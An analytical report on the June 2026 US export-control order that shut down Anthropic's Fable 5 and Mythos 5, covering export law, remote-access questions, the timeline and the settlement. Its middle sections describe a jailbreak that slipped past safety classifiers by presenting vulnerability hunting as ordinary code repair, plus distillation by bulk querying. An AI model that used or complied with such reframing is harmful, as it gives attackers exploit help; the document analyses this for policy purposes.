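# Safety records and government intervention in frontier AI: the evidence from export controls

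## Government intervention in AI deployment and how export controls work

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two AI models that customers were already using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had built both on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Anthropic is also known for testing its models at length, publishing the results and warning the public about the technology.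 This safety work may have failed to protect the company from intervention, or it may have drawn officials' attention in the first place. It may also have been irrelevant, if officials react instead to a model's capability, the company's upcoming products, its relationship with the government, or whoever contacts them that week.

### Degrees of intervention

To compare cases, this report defines an intervention as a government act that delays, restricts, stops or formally investigates the deployment of a particular AI model or a particular developer's models. General laws that bind every company alike don't count. Interventions range from mildest to most severe roughly as follows.

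1. Informal request. Officials ask a developer to change or withdraw something, with no legal order behind them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious.
2. Staged release. The developer starts with a small group of users because the government wants it to. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, under protest, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.
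3. Investigation. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about ChatGPT.
4. Exclusion from procurement. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon gave the company a supply-chain risk designation, a defence measure that excludes a supplier from military contracts. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that no US company had received one before.
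5. Licence requirement. The developer needs the government's permission for some or all users. The order of 12 June is the example.
6. Shutdown. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks.

The ordering reflects only how much control over a deployment the government takes from the developer. The steps are not evenly spaced. A company that sells mostly to the military would much rather face the investigation than the procurement ban, while a consumer company might prefer the ban.

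Two cases are hard to classify. A request that the developer turns down doesn't change the deployment, so it isn't an intervention until something else follows. The June order fits two steps because it legally required a licence only for foreign users, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and switched both models off for everyone. The number of shutdowns therefore depends on whether one counts what the government ordered or what happened next, so it makes sense to record both.

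The line between a request and an order is also less clear than a list suggests. Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to Model* (2026), questions how voluntary the review process can be after that. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the scheme was in effect mandatory, though he gave the administration some credit for recognising that models this powerful need regulation. R Street Institute was more critical, concluding that the letter was the preclearance regime the executive order had disclaimed, with less process. On either view, a developer that receives a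 request has to consider that an order might follow.

### What might predict an intervention

One possible influence on government intervention is a developer's safety record, which is what it has done about safety over time, including its testing, safeguards, incidents and responses to reported flaws. Safety documentation is narrower. It is what the developer publishes, such as safety policies, risk reports and system cards (reports released with a model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards). Outsiders can see the documentation far more easily than the rest of the record, but it is a poor substitute for the full record because the amount a company publishes may not reflect how careful it is.

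Capability is the obvious rival explanation, and people also confuse two versions of it. Capability rank is a model's position among other models by measured ability, overall or in one field such as cyberattack. A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability above which a rule or an official treats a model as dangerous. If officials respond to rank, the leading developer is always the one at risk of intervention, but if they respond to a threshold, every developer that crosses it is at risk, and a year later that may be all of them.

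Commercial timing is how close an intervention falls to a business event such as a product launch or a share sale. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order arrived. That timing is striking, though flaws in a new product also tend to appear when people first use it.

Each of these factors raises three questions. The first is whether it predicts intervention, so that knowing it in advance would improve forecasts. The second is whether it causes intervention, so that a developer who changed only that factor would face a different risk. The third is whether it mattered in a particular case. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

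The length of a developer's system card could predict government intervention without causing it. If the developers with the strongest models also publish the longest cards, because they have the most to test, length would predict intervention quite well, but a developer that stopped publishing would not lower its risk of intervention. A card could also lead to a particular intervention, for example if an official read it, became alarmed and drafted an order, even if cards are poor predictors across the industry. Testing whether cards predict interventions requires a count that includes the developers the government left alone. Testing whether they cause interventions also requires some way to account for everything else that differs between developers. Judging whether a card mattered in a single case requires evidence of who knew what, when they knew it, and what they would have done otherwise.

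### From the statute to the letter

Congress has enacted no federal regime for halting an AI system, as Perez points out, so an official who wants to stop one has to use a law written for something else, such as export law. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman describes this use of export controls and supply-chain designations as "ad hoc legal contortions".

In June, officials used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules under the Act, called the Export Administration Regulations, and runs the licensing.

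A company that wants to export something typically starts by checking whether the regulations cover it as a commodity, software or "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another covered item. The company then looks for the item on a control list, where each entry has a classification number. The entry and the destination country together determine whether the company needs a licence. Even an unlisted item can need one if the recipient or purpose is of a forbidden kind, under rules that lawyers call catch-all controls. If a licence is needed, the company applies to the Bureau and may not ship until it receives one.

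Five facts determine an exporter's obligations under the regulations: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and conduct. Conduct refers to acts such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project, not to how responsibly a company behaves.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. If export controls covered files of weights, the Bureau might treat the same file from the same company differently depending on its destination and recipient. It might let the file go to a data centre in Ottawa, require a licence application for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and refuse the export if the customer in Kuala Lumpur turned out to work for a Chinese intelligence service.

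This process takes time when the item is new and not on any list. An is-informed letter avoids that delay by telling one company, without a published rule, that it now needs a licence for a named export. The Bureau sends the letter in confidence, and it takes effect immediately. HSF Kramer mentions letters to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China, and the lawyer Brian Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, says Commerce uses the power fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment. Such letters usually concern particular counterparties, and a public rule often follows. Egan objects to the breadth of the Anthropic letter, which cut off every foreign national's access to a product that had previously needed no licence.

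Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the Bureau require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for an order that covers Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can do to computer networks, but it knows of no precedent for using that ground to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

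The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a controlled blueprint to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the rule because of what it would do to American business. The letter to Anthropic had no such exemption at first, so it covered the company's own foreign staff, including, presumably, people who had worked on the models.

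### Where an exporter's care counts

Officials deciding whether to impose an export control almost never have to consider whether the exporter is careful. In section 4817, Congress told officials who identify emerging technologies to weigh how far foreign countries have developed them, how a control would affect their development in the United States, and whether a control would limit their spread. The list does not include the record of the company holding the technology. Cremean (2026) reads economic considerations as a restraint on the Act's reach over these technologies, which is consistent with the listed factors.

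Safeguards can still matter indirectly, because section 744.22 tests for an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, and that risk depends partly on whether the safeguards work. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the June order. Whether concern about certain dangerous outputs could justify a ban on all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough, which the two sides disputed. A safeguard can therefore count as a fact about the item, but years of good conduct count only to the extent that they make today's safeguard hold. Under this test, a developer with a long and honourable record and one gap in its safeguards is worse off than a newcomer with no record and no gap.

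Care matters more directly at the later stages of licensing and penalties. In licensing, the Bureau's January 2025 rule on AI rewarded care by the recipient, since certain data-centre operators could get standing permission to receive advanced chips if they met baseline security obligations. The exporter's own conduct is considered at the penalty stage. The Act allows the department to set fines according to the seriousness of a violation, the culpability of the violator and its cooperation in disclosing it, and the Bureau's enforcement guidelines count a working compliance programme in a company's favour. These provisions do not help a company that receives a letter without having violated anything.

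If safety records predict export controls, they must do so through officials' judgement, which depends on what officials infer from the record, what they learn from the documents and whom they trust, because the form has no box for safety records. The absence of a published standard leaves more room for that judgement. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might be using. Under the narrower one, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. Under the broader one, it would consider only whether the model has a sensitive capability, which nearly every frontier model has. Hoefer thinks the broader standard is easier to administer and harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.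 Section 4817 fits the narrower standard better because it covers foreign development and whether a control would work.

### The model-weight rule of January 2025

The government had already tried the slower, more public route of issuing a rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, with a tiered worldwide licensing system and caps for particular countries. It also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The entry used training compute as a proxy for capability and covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from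 malicious actors while giving access to places and companies willing to accept safety and security measures.

Every developer could have told from that rule whether its model was covered. A good or bad safety record would not have changed that. The rule also would not have affected the customers who later lost access to Fable 5, because a company that hosts its model does not send customers the weights.

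The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it (JD Supra, 2025). On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation", and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau did not formally remove the rule's entry for model weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that removed it, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states in its summary that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

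Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic seems odder than most accounts suggest, because the regulations still contained a control written for frontier models, which the department was declining to use. The private letter it sent instead had a wider effect on ordinary users than the abandoned rule would have had. Mayer Brown also sees a shift in what was controlled, from weights in the 2025 rule to the models themselves in the letter, which Commerce had not previously treated as controlled technology.

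### Is remote use of a model an export?

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology. The government therefore plausibly has authority over foreign employees who handle the weights, although Rozenshtein observes that barring them might remove some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

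Serving customers abroad raises the separate question of whether Anthropic has exported anything. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt, a server in the United States runs the model and sends back text. The weights, architecture and source code stay where they were.

For years the Bureau answered no to questions of this kind. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on and which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, so long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In a 2016 rule the Bureau added that merely potential access to technology is not a release,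 because it does not reveal the technology. The House of Representatives evidently thought the law had a gap here, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The vote deserves less weight than the opinions and the rule, because a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

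Commerce has not published a full argument for its position. The best one comes from Rozenshtein, outside the department, and it concerns the model's reply rather than its weights. The regulations cover certain cyberattack tools, and information necessary to develop or use a covered item is itself technology. If a foreign user finds a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and receives working instructions for such a tool, that reply has crossed the border even though the model stayed in the country. On this argument, the old opinions are no obstacle, because they rested on the assumption that the remote user received no controlled technology.

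This argument seems right, but the order went further than it supports. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models but did not identify any outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help to build. Most of the models' replies concern things like spreadsheets and essays. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous outputs, the government has to show that the safeguards cannot separate those outputs from harmless ones. It also has to treat replies that do not yet exist as already released.

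A second argument for the government relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. If that works, giving someone access to the model gradually transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which humans can read, but not object code, which machines run, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laborious extraction should not count for models either. This comparison somewhat understates the government's case, because extraction from models is more than a bare possibility: Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models by systematic querying. Still, that complaint supports a rule against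 bulk querying much better than a rule against a single foreign user, such as a Canadian, reading one answer.

Some arguments on the other side are weak. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might use an exception for software that has been widely disseminated. But if serving the model to one user releases nothing, it is hard to see how serving it to millions disseminates the software. Lawyers can and would plead both arguments in the alternative, but a judge who accepted that serving the model releases nothing would have little reason to accept that the software has been widely disseminated.

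Harvard Law Review concludes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have given Commerce an even weaker legal basis. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under that act, but it bars controls on "informational materials", a phrase that may well include what a language model writes.

Under the regulations as they stood in June 2026, the critics have the better case on ordinary customers, and the government has a respectable one on particular outputs. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau restricts remote users by controlling the shipment of chips, which everyone agrees is an export, so the rule leaves open whether logging in to a server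 is also an export. Wiley judges that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

### Limits on court review

A company that thinks an order goes beyond the law would normally ask a court to strike it down under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. But the 2018 Act exempts the department's export-control functions from that statute's provisions on judicial review, so a challenger cannot simply argue that the decision was arbitrary or badly reasoned. It has to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Courts also tend to give the government leeway on national security, and in the week after the order, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that judges would reject the government's defence.

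The only test so far came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint alleged that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, which is the kind of claim the exemption still allows. But Fable 5 was back in service worldwide on 1 July. Legion then dropped the suit, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and the court never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

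## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Because Legion dropped its lawsuit, no court tested either side's version of events. Outsiders know about the June order from Anthropic's public statements, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters, a few remarks by President Trump and David Sacks, and many anonymous officials and people close to the company. Nearly everyone in that last group had a stake in how the events were reported. All times below are US Eastern.

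### April to 9 June: distrust before the launch

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American launch partners and then added about 40 more US companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of those 50 was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

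According to Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), the White House maintains that it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of foreign access around the start of June, while a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecom firm without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the flaw Amazon found gave officials an occasion for a measure that one agency already wanted. If Anthropic had cleared the 50 extra names with officials first, it would have removed a grievance with little downside for itself, though that alone probably would not have prevented the order.

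Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both favoured the voluntary vetting system in Trump's executive order of 2 June, and that the late resistance came from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model would qualify for early government review. Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before passing it to other trusted partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order, when the agencies had no finished framework for the company to follow.

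Officials nonetheless told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, which is hard to reconcile with its text. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more plausible version of the complaint, citing multiple sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. If those sources are right, Anthropic knew that officials expected more than the text required.

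The government knew about the launch in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic gave notice several times and met no objection. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed the model. Anthropic said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, since probably no developer can prevent them all.

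The two sides do not seem to have settled what would happen when someone found a jailbreak. If they had agreed beforehand on which jailbreaks would justify withdrawing the model, they would probably have avoided the order. More testing might not have helped, because thousands of hours of it had given nobody a reason to stop the launch, and Amazon had its finding within two days of release.

### 9 to 11 June: Amazon's report

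Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. After the launch, its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, which rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that resemble cyberattacks. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises a blog post about the finding by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. According to her post, the model refused a direct request to look for security flaws in a piece of code but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair. A repair reveals where the flaw was, so it could also help an attacker.

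Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan write. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the finding on Thursday 11 June, but accounts differ on how this came about. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, and took their advice to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, considers it unclear which account is right. If the first is, the order began with a chance remark, whereas the second implies that officials were already looking for problems with the model and that someone would probably have brought them one eventually.

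Bessent was a natural person to call, though he does not run a laboratory that tests AI models. According to Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, he had followed Mythos closely because large banks planned to use it. The executive order had also just given his department a leading role. Jassy also raised concerns with him about the cyber abilities of every frontier model, including those of other developers, but officials acted against only one developer.

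Jassy or Bessent could probably have prevented the order, at least that week, if either had passed the report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI already tested Anthropic's models by agreement and could have tried the method on other companies' models before anyone called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is less clear whether the order would have been avoided if Amazon had said nothing. Sources told Axios that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name the companies or describe what they had found.

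A White House official told Politico that the administration consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The official did not say whether the NSA reproduced the method, compared Fable 5 with other models, or only read the report. Reproducing the method would show that the safeguard had a gap, but only a comparison with other models would show whether the gap gave an attacker anything new.

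### 12 June: the calls, the deadline and the letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the most exact time in Friday's sequence of events. Most of the other times come from anonymous sources on one side.

| Time on 12 June | Event | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet about the model | Officials, to Politico |
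| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic source, to Axios |
| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | Person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access worldwide | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

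Officials say they begged Anthropic for hours. A person close to the company told Politico that there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline. The timing is consistent with both accounts, because the deadline expired at 2:30 pm and the letter came almost three hours later. It is less consistent with an official's statement to Axios that the talks took place early on Friday. Officials also told Politico that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false". Even if the officials are right about the retreat, it seems to have delayed them by only about an hour.

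Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials in all. He argued that Amazon's method was narrow because it unlocked one kind of task, whereas a universal jailbreak would remove the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. The officials said that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

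A temporary pause was the choice most likely to have avoided the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "this would have never happened". Officials had an obvious interest in that account, and two other reports weaken it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have achieved that by improving a classifier. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with it.

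If either concern drove the decision, officials might have prolonged a short pause. Even so, Commerce would have had little reason to send a letter that evening about models that were already off. Anthropic would have avoided the order by pausing, but the government would still have intervened, since complying with an informal request also takes a model away from its users.

Lutnick then called Amodei at Trump's direction to announce the letter, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's reading of it in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

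After reading the letter, Amodei called back and pointed out that it meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official. If the official is right, Commerce intended a shutdown for everyone, which makes the order easier to classify than its legal form suggests. The department could have limited the order to Mythos 5, exempted Anthropic's own staff, or allowed a few days to build a nationality check, any of which might have kept Fable 5 running for many Americans.

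### The two accounts

Sacks made the administration's case on the record in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and wrote that the warning came from a trusted partner of both sides and that the administration issued the controls reluctantly. Anonymous officials added that the company's attitude had destroyed their trust. One described its "recklessness" to Fox Business, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". Politico reports that officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not switch the model off over a known vulnerability.

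Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process grounded in technical facts, but objected that this order did not follow such a process. People close to the company say that it never refused to fix anything.

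The accounts overlap more than the people giving them tend to admit. Everyone agrees that officials wanted the models taken offline and that Anthropic kept them available until the letter came. The officials who briefed Politico say Amodei asked for time, which is some way short of the refusal that Sacks alleges. The difference may not have mattered much to officials who believed that attackers could use the flaw that night.

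Anthropic's complaint about the evidence is accurate but incomplete. The government may well have described the flaw only over the phone, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about it, and Anthropic wrote that same evening that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. The company therefore knew the likely subject. It may not have known whether officials were aware of something worse, which would explain why it kept asking.

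Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It left out that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replies that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. That is a good answer, but an official who had read Amazon's report had some reason to suspect the company of playing down the findings when it called them minor.

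Officials could have sent Anthropic the evidence in writing and given the company the weekend to respond. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday anyway. That approach might have avoided the order, but a pause would have been more likely to work, because Anthropic was still calling the concern overblown on Monday.

### The experts' letter and the reported NSA test

On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and soon had more than 100. The signatories argued that Amazon's method only got Fable 5 to review code for security, which defenders do every day. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they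 considered Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and thought the order would hurt defenders while adversaries caught up. Moussouris, who signed, also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

The experts probably have the better case on the particular finding. Anthropic's later tests support them, although a company testing its own product is not neutral, and the administration has offered assurances but no test results. The experts' case is weaker on what the finding implied about the other safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the model without safeguards too dangerous to release. Fable 5 differed from that model only in its safeguards, so an easy way around one of them was a reason to worry about the others.

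Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A bypass can therefore get requests in that margin answered without unlocking the dangerous material, and Anthropic replies that Amazon's did only this. Officials cited by Fox Business say instead that Amazon and the five other companies unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. The two accounts cannot both be true of the same method, and the publicly available evidence favours Anthropic's.

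The choice of Moussouris as a reviewer hurt Anthropic's standing with the White House. A source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Kahn suggests that her involvement may therefore have helped bring on the order, but by Axios' account the administration took offence after the models went offline, when it could only have made the talks harder.

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Many people online took his statement as confirmation of a breach.

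It described an authorised exercise on the government's own networks. A US official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (published by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*). The NSA declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, confirmed that he had quoted Warner accurately but objected that people had taken the line out of context (IBTimes UK, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). Warner had been arguing for faster testing of models before release.

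The quotation is therefore second-hand, and the one official who has explained it described it in considerably milder terms. The test also used Mythos without Fable 5's safeguards, so it could not have shown that those safeguards failed. It may still have mattered, because if the NSA had recently seen Mythos find holes in classified systems, its officials had a strong reason to fear any report of a way around the safeguards. That would also help explain an official's remark about hardening the government's systems first.

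### 13 June to 1 July: talks and settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The talks ended without agreement because officials still believed that users could reach Mythos's stronger cyber abilities through Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Two days later, Amodei and Trump attended the same session of the G7 summit in France. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that work was under way on a deal that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

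Trump's view had already softened. In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 19 June, Marc Caputo asked whether he considered Anthropic or its chief executive a danger to the country. "Not now, but a week ago, maybe," Trump replied. He praised Amodei for responding "very quickly" and "very responsibly", although his officials had described the calls of 12 June differently. He also said that a competitor and part owner had "turned Anthropic in", and he did not rule out using emergency powers against the company. The controls were still in force on both models, so Amodei's conduct probably changed Trump's mind more than any repair did.

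As the talks became more technical, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took a larger part, going through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, and that CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Each side emphasised what favoured it, but the two accounts are compatible, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed.

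Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 first, for a limited group. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the public version, Commerce could name every organisation that would get it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

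Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA the next day, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost nineteen days after users lost access to it.

The settlement had a technical part and a political one. For the technical part, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right that a fix would make the model less useful, but wrong that nobody could fix the flaw, at least for this one method.

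On the political side, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. Earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
2. Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, with the new safeguards shared for independent testing.
3. Dedicated staff and computing power for joint security research.
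4. Work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company also agreed to collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Most of these commitments have little to do with Amazon's method. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The new commitments expand that arrangement, but Anthropic made them after Commerce had shown that it could impose controls in an afternoon. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much like the preclearance that Trump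 had disclaimed in the executive order four weeks earlier.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On the evidence Anthropic has published, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on ease of use and, once Moussouris had described it, on discoverability. Much of the dispute on 12 June reflected this difference, as Amodei argued that the method gave an attacker little, while officials had just learned how simple it was. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale in May, the dispute could at least have been shorter.

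Some of the order's effects remained after the settlement. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

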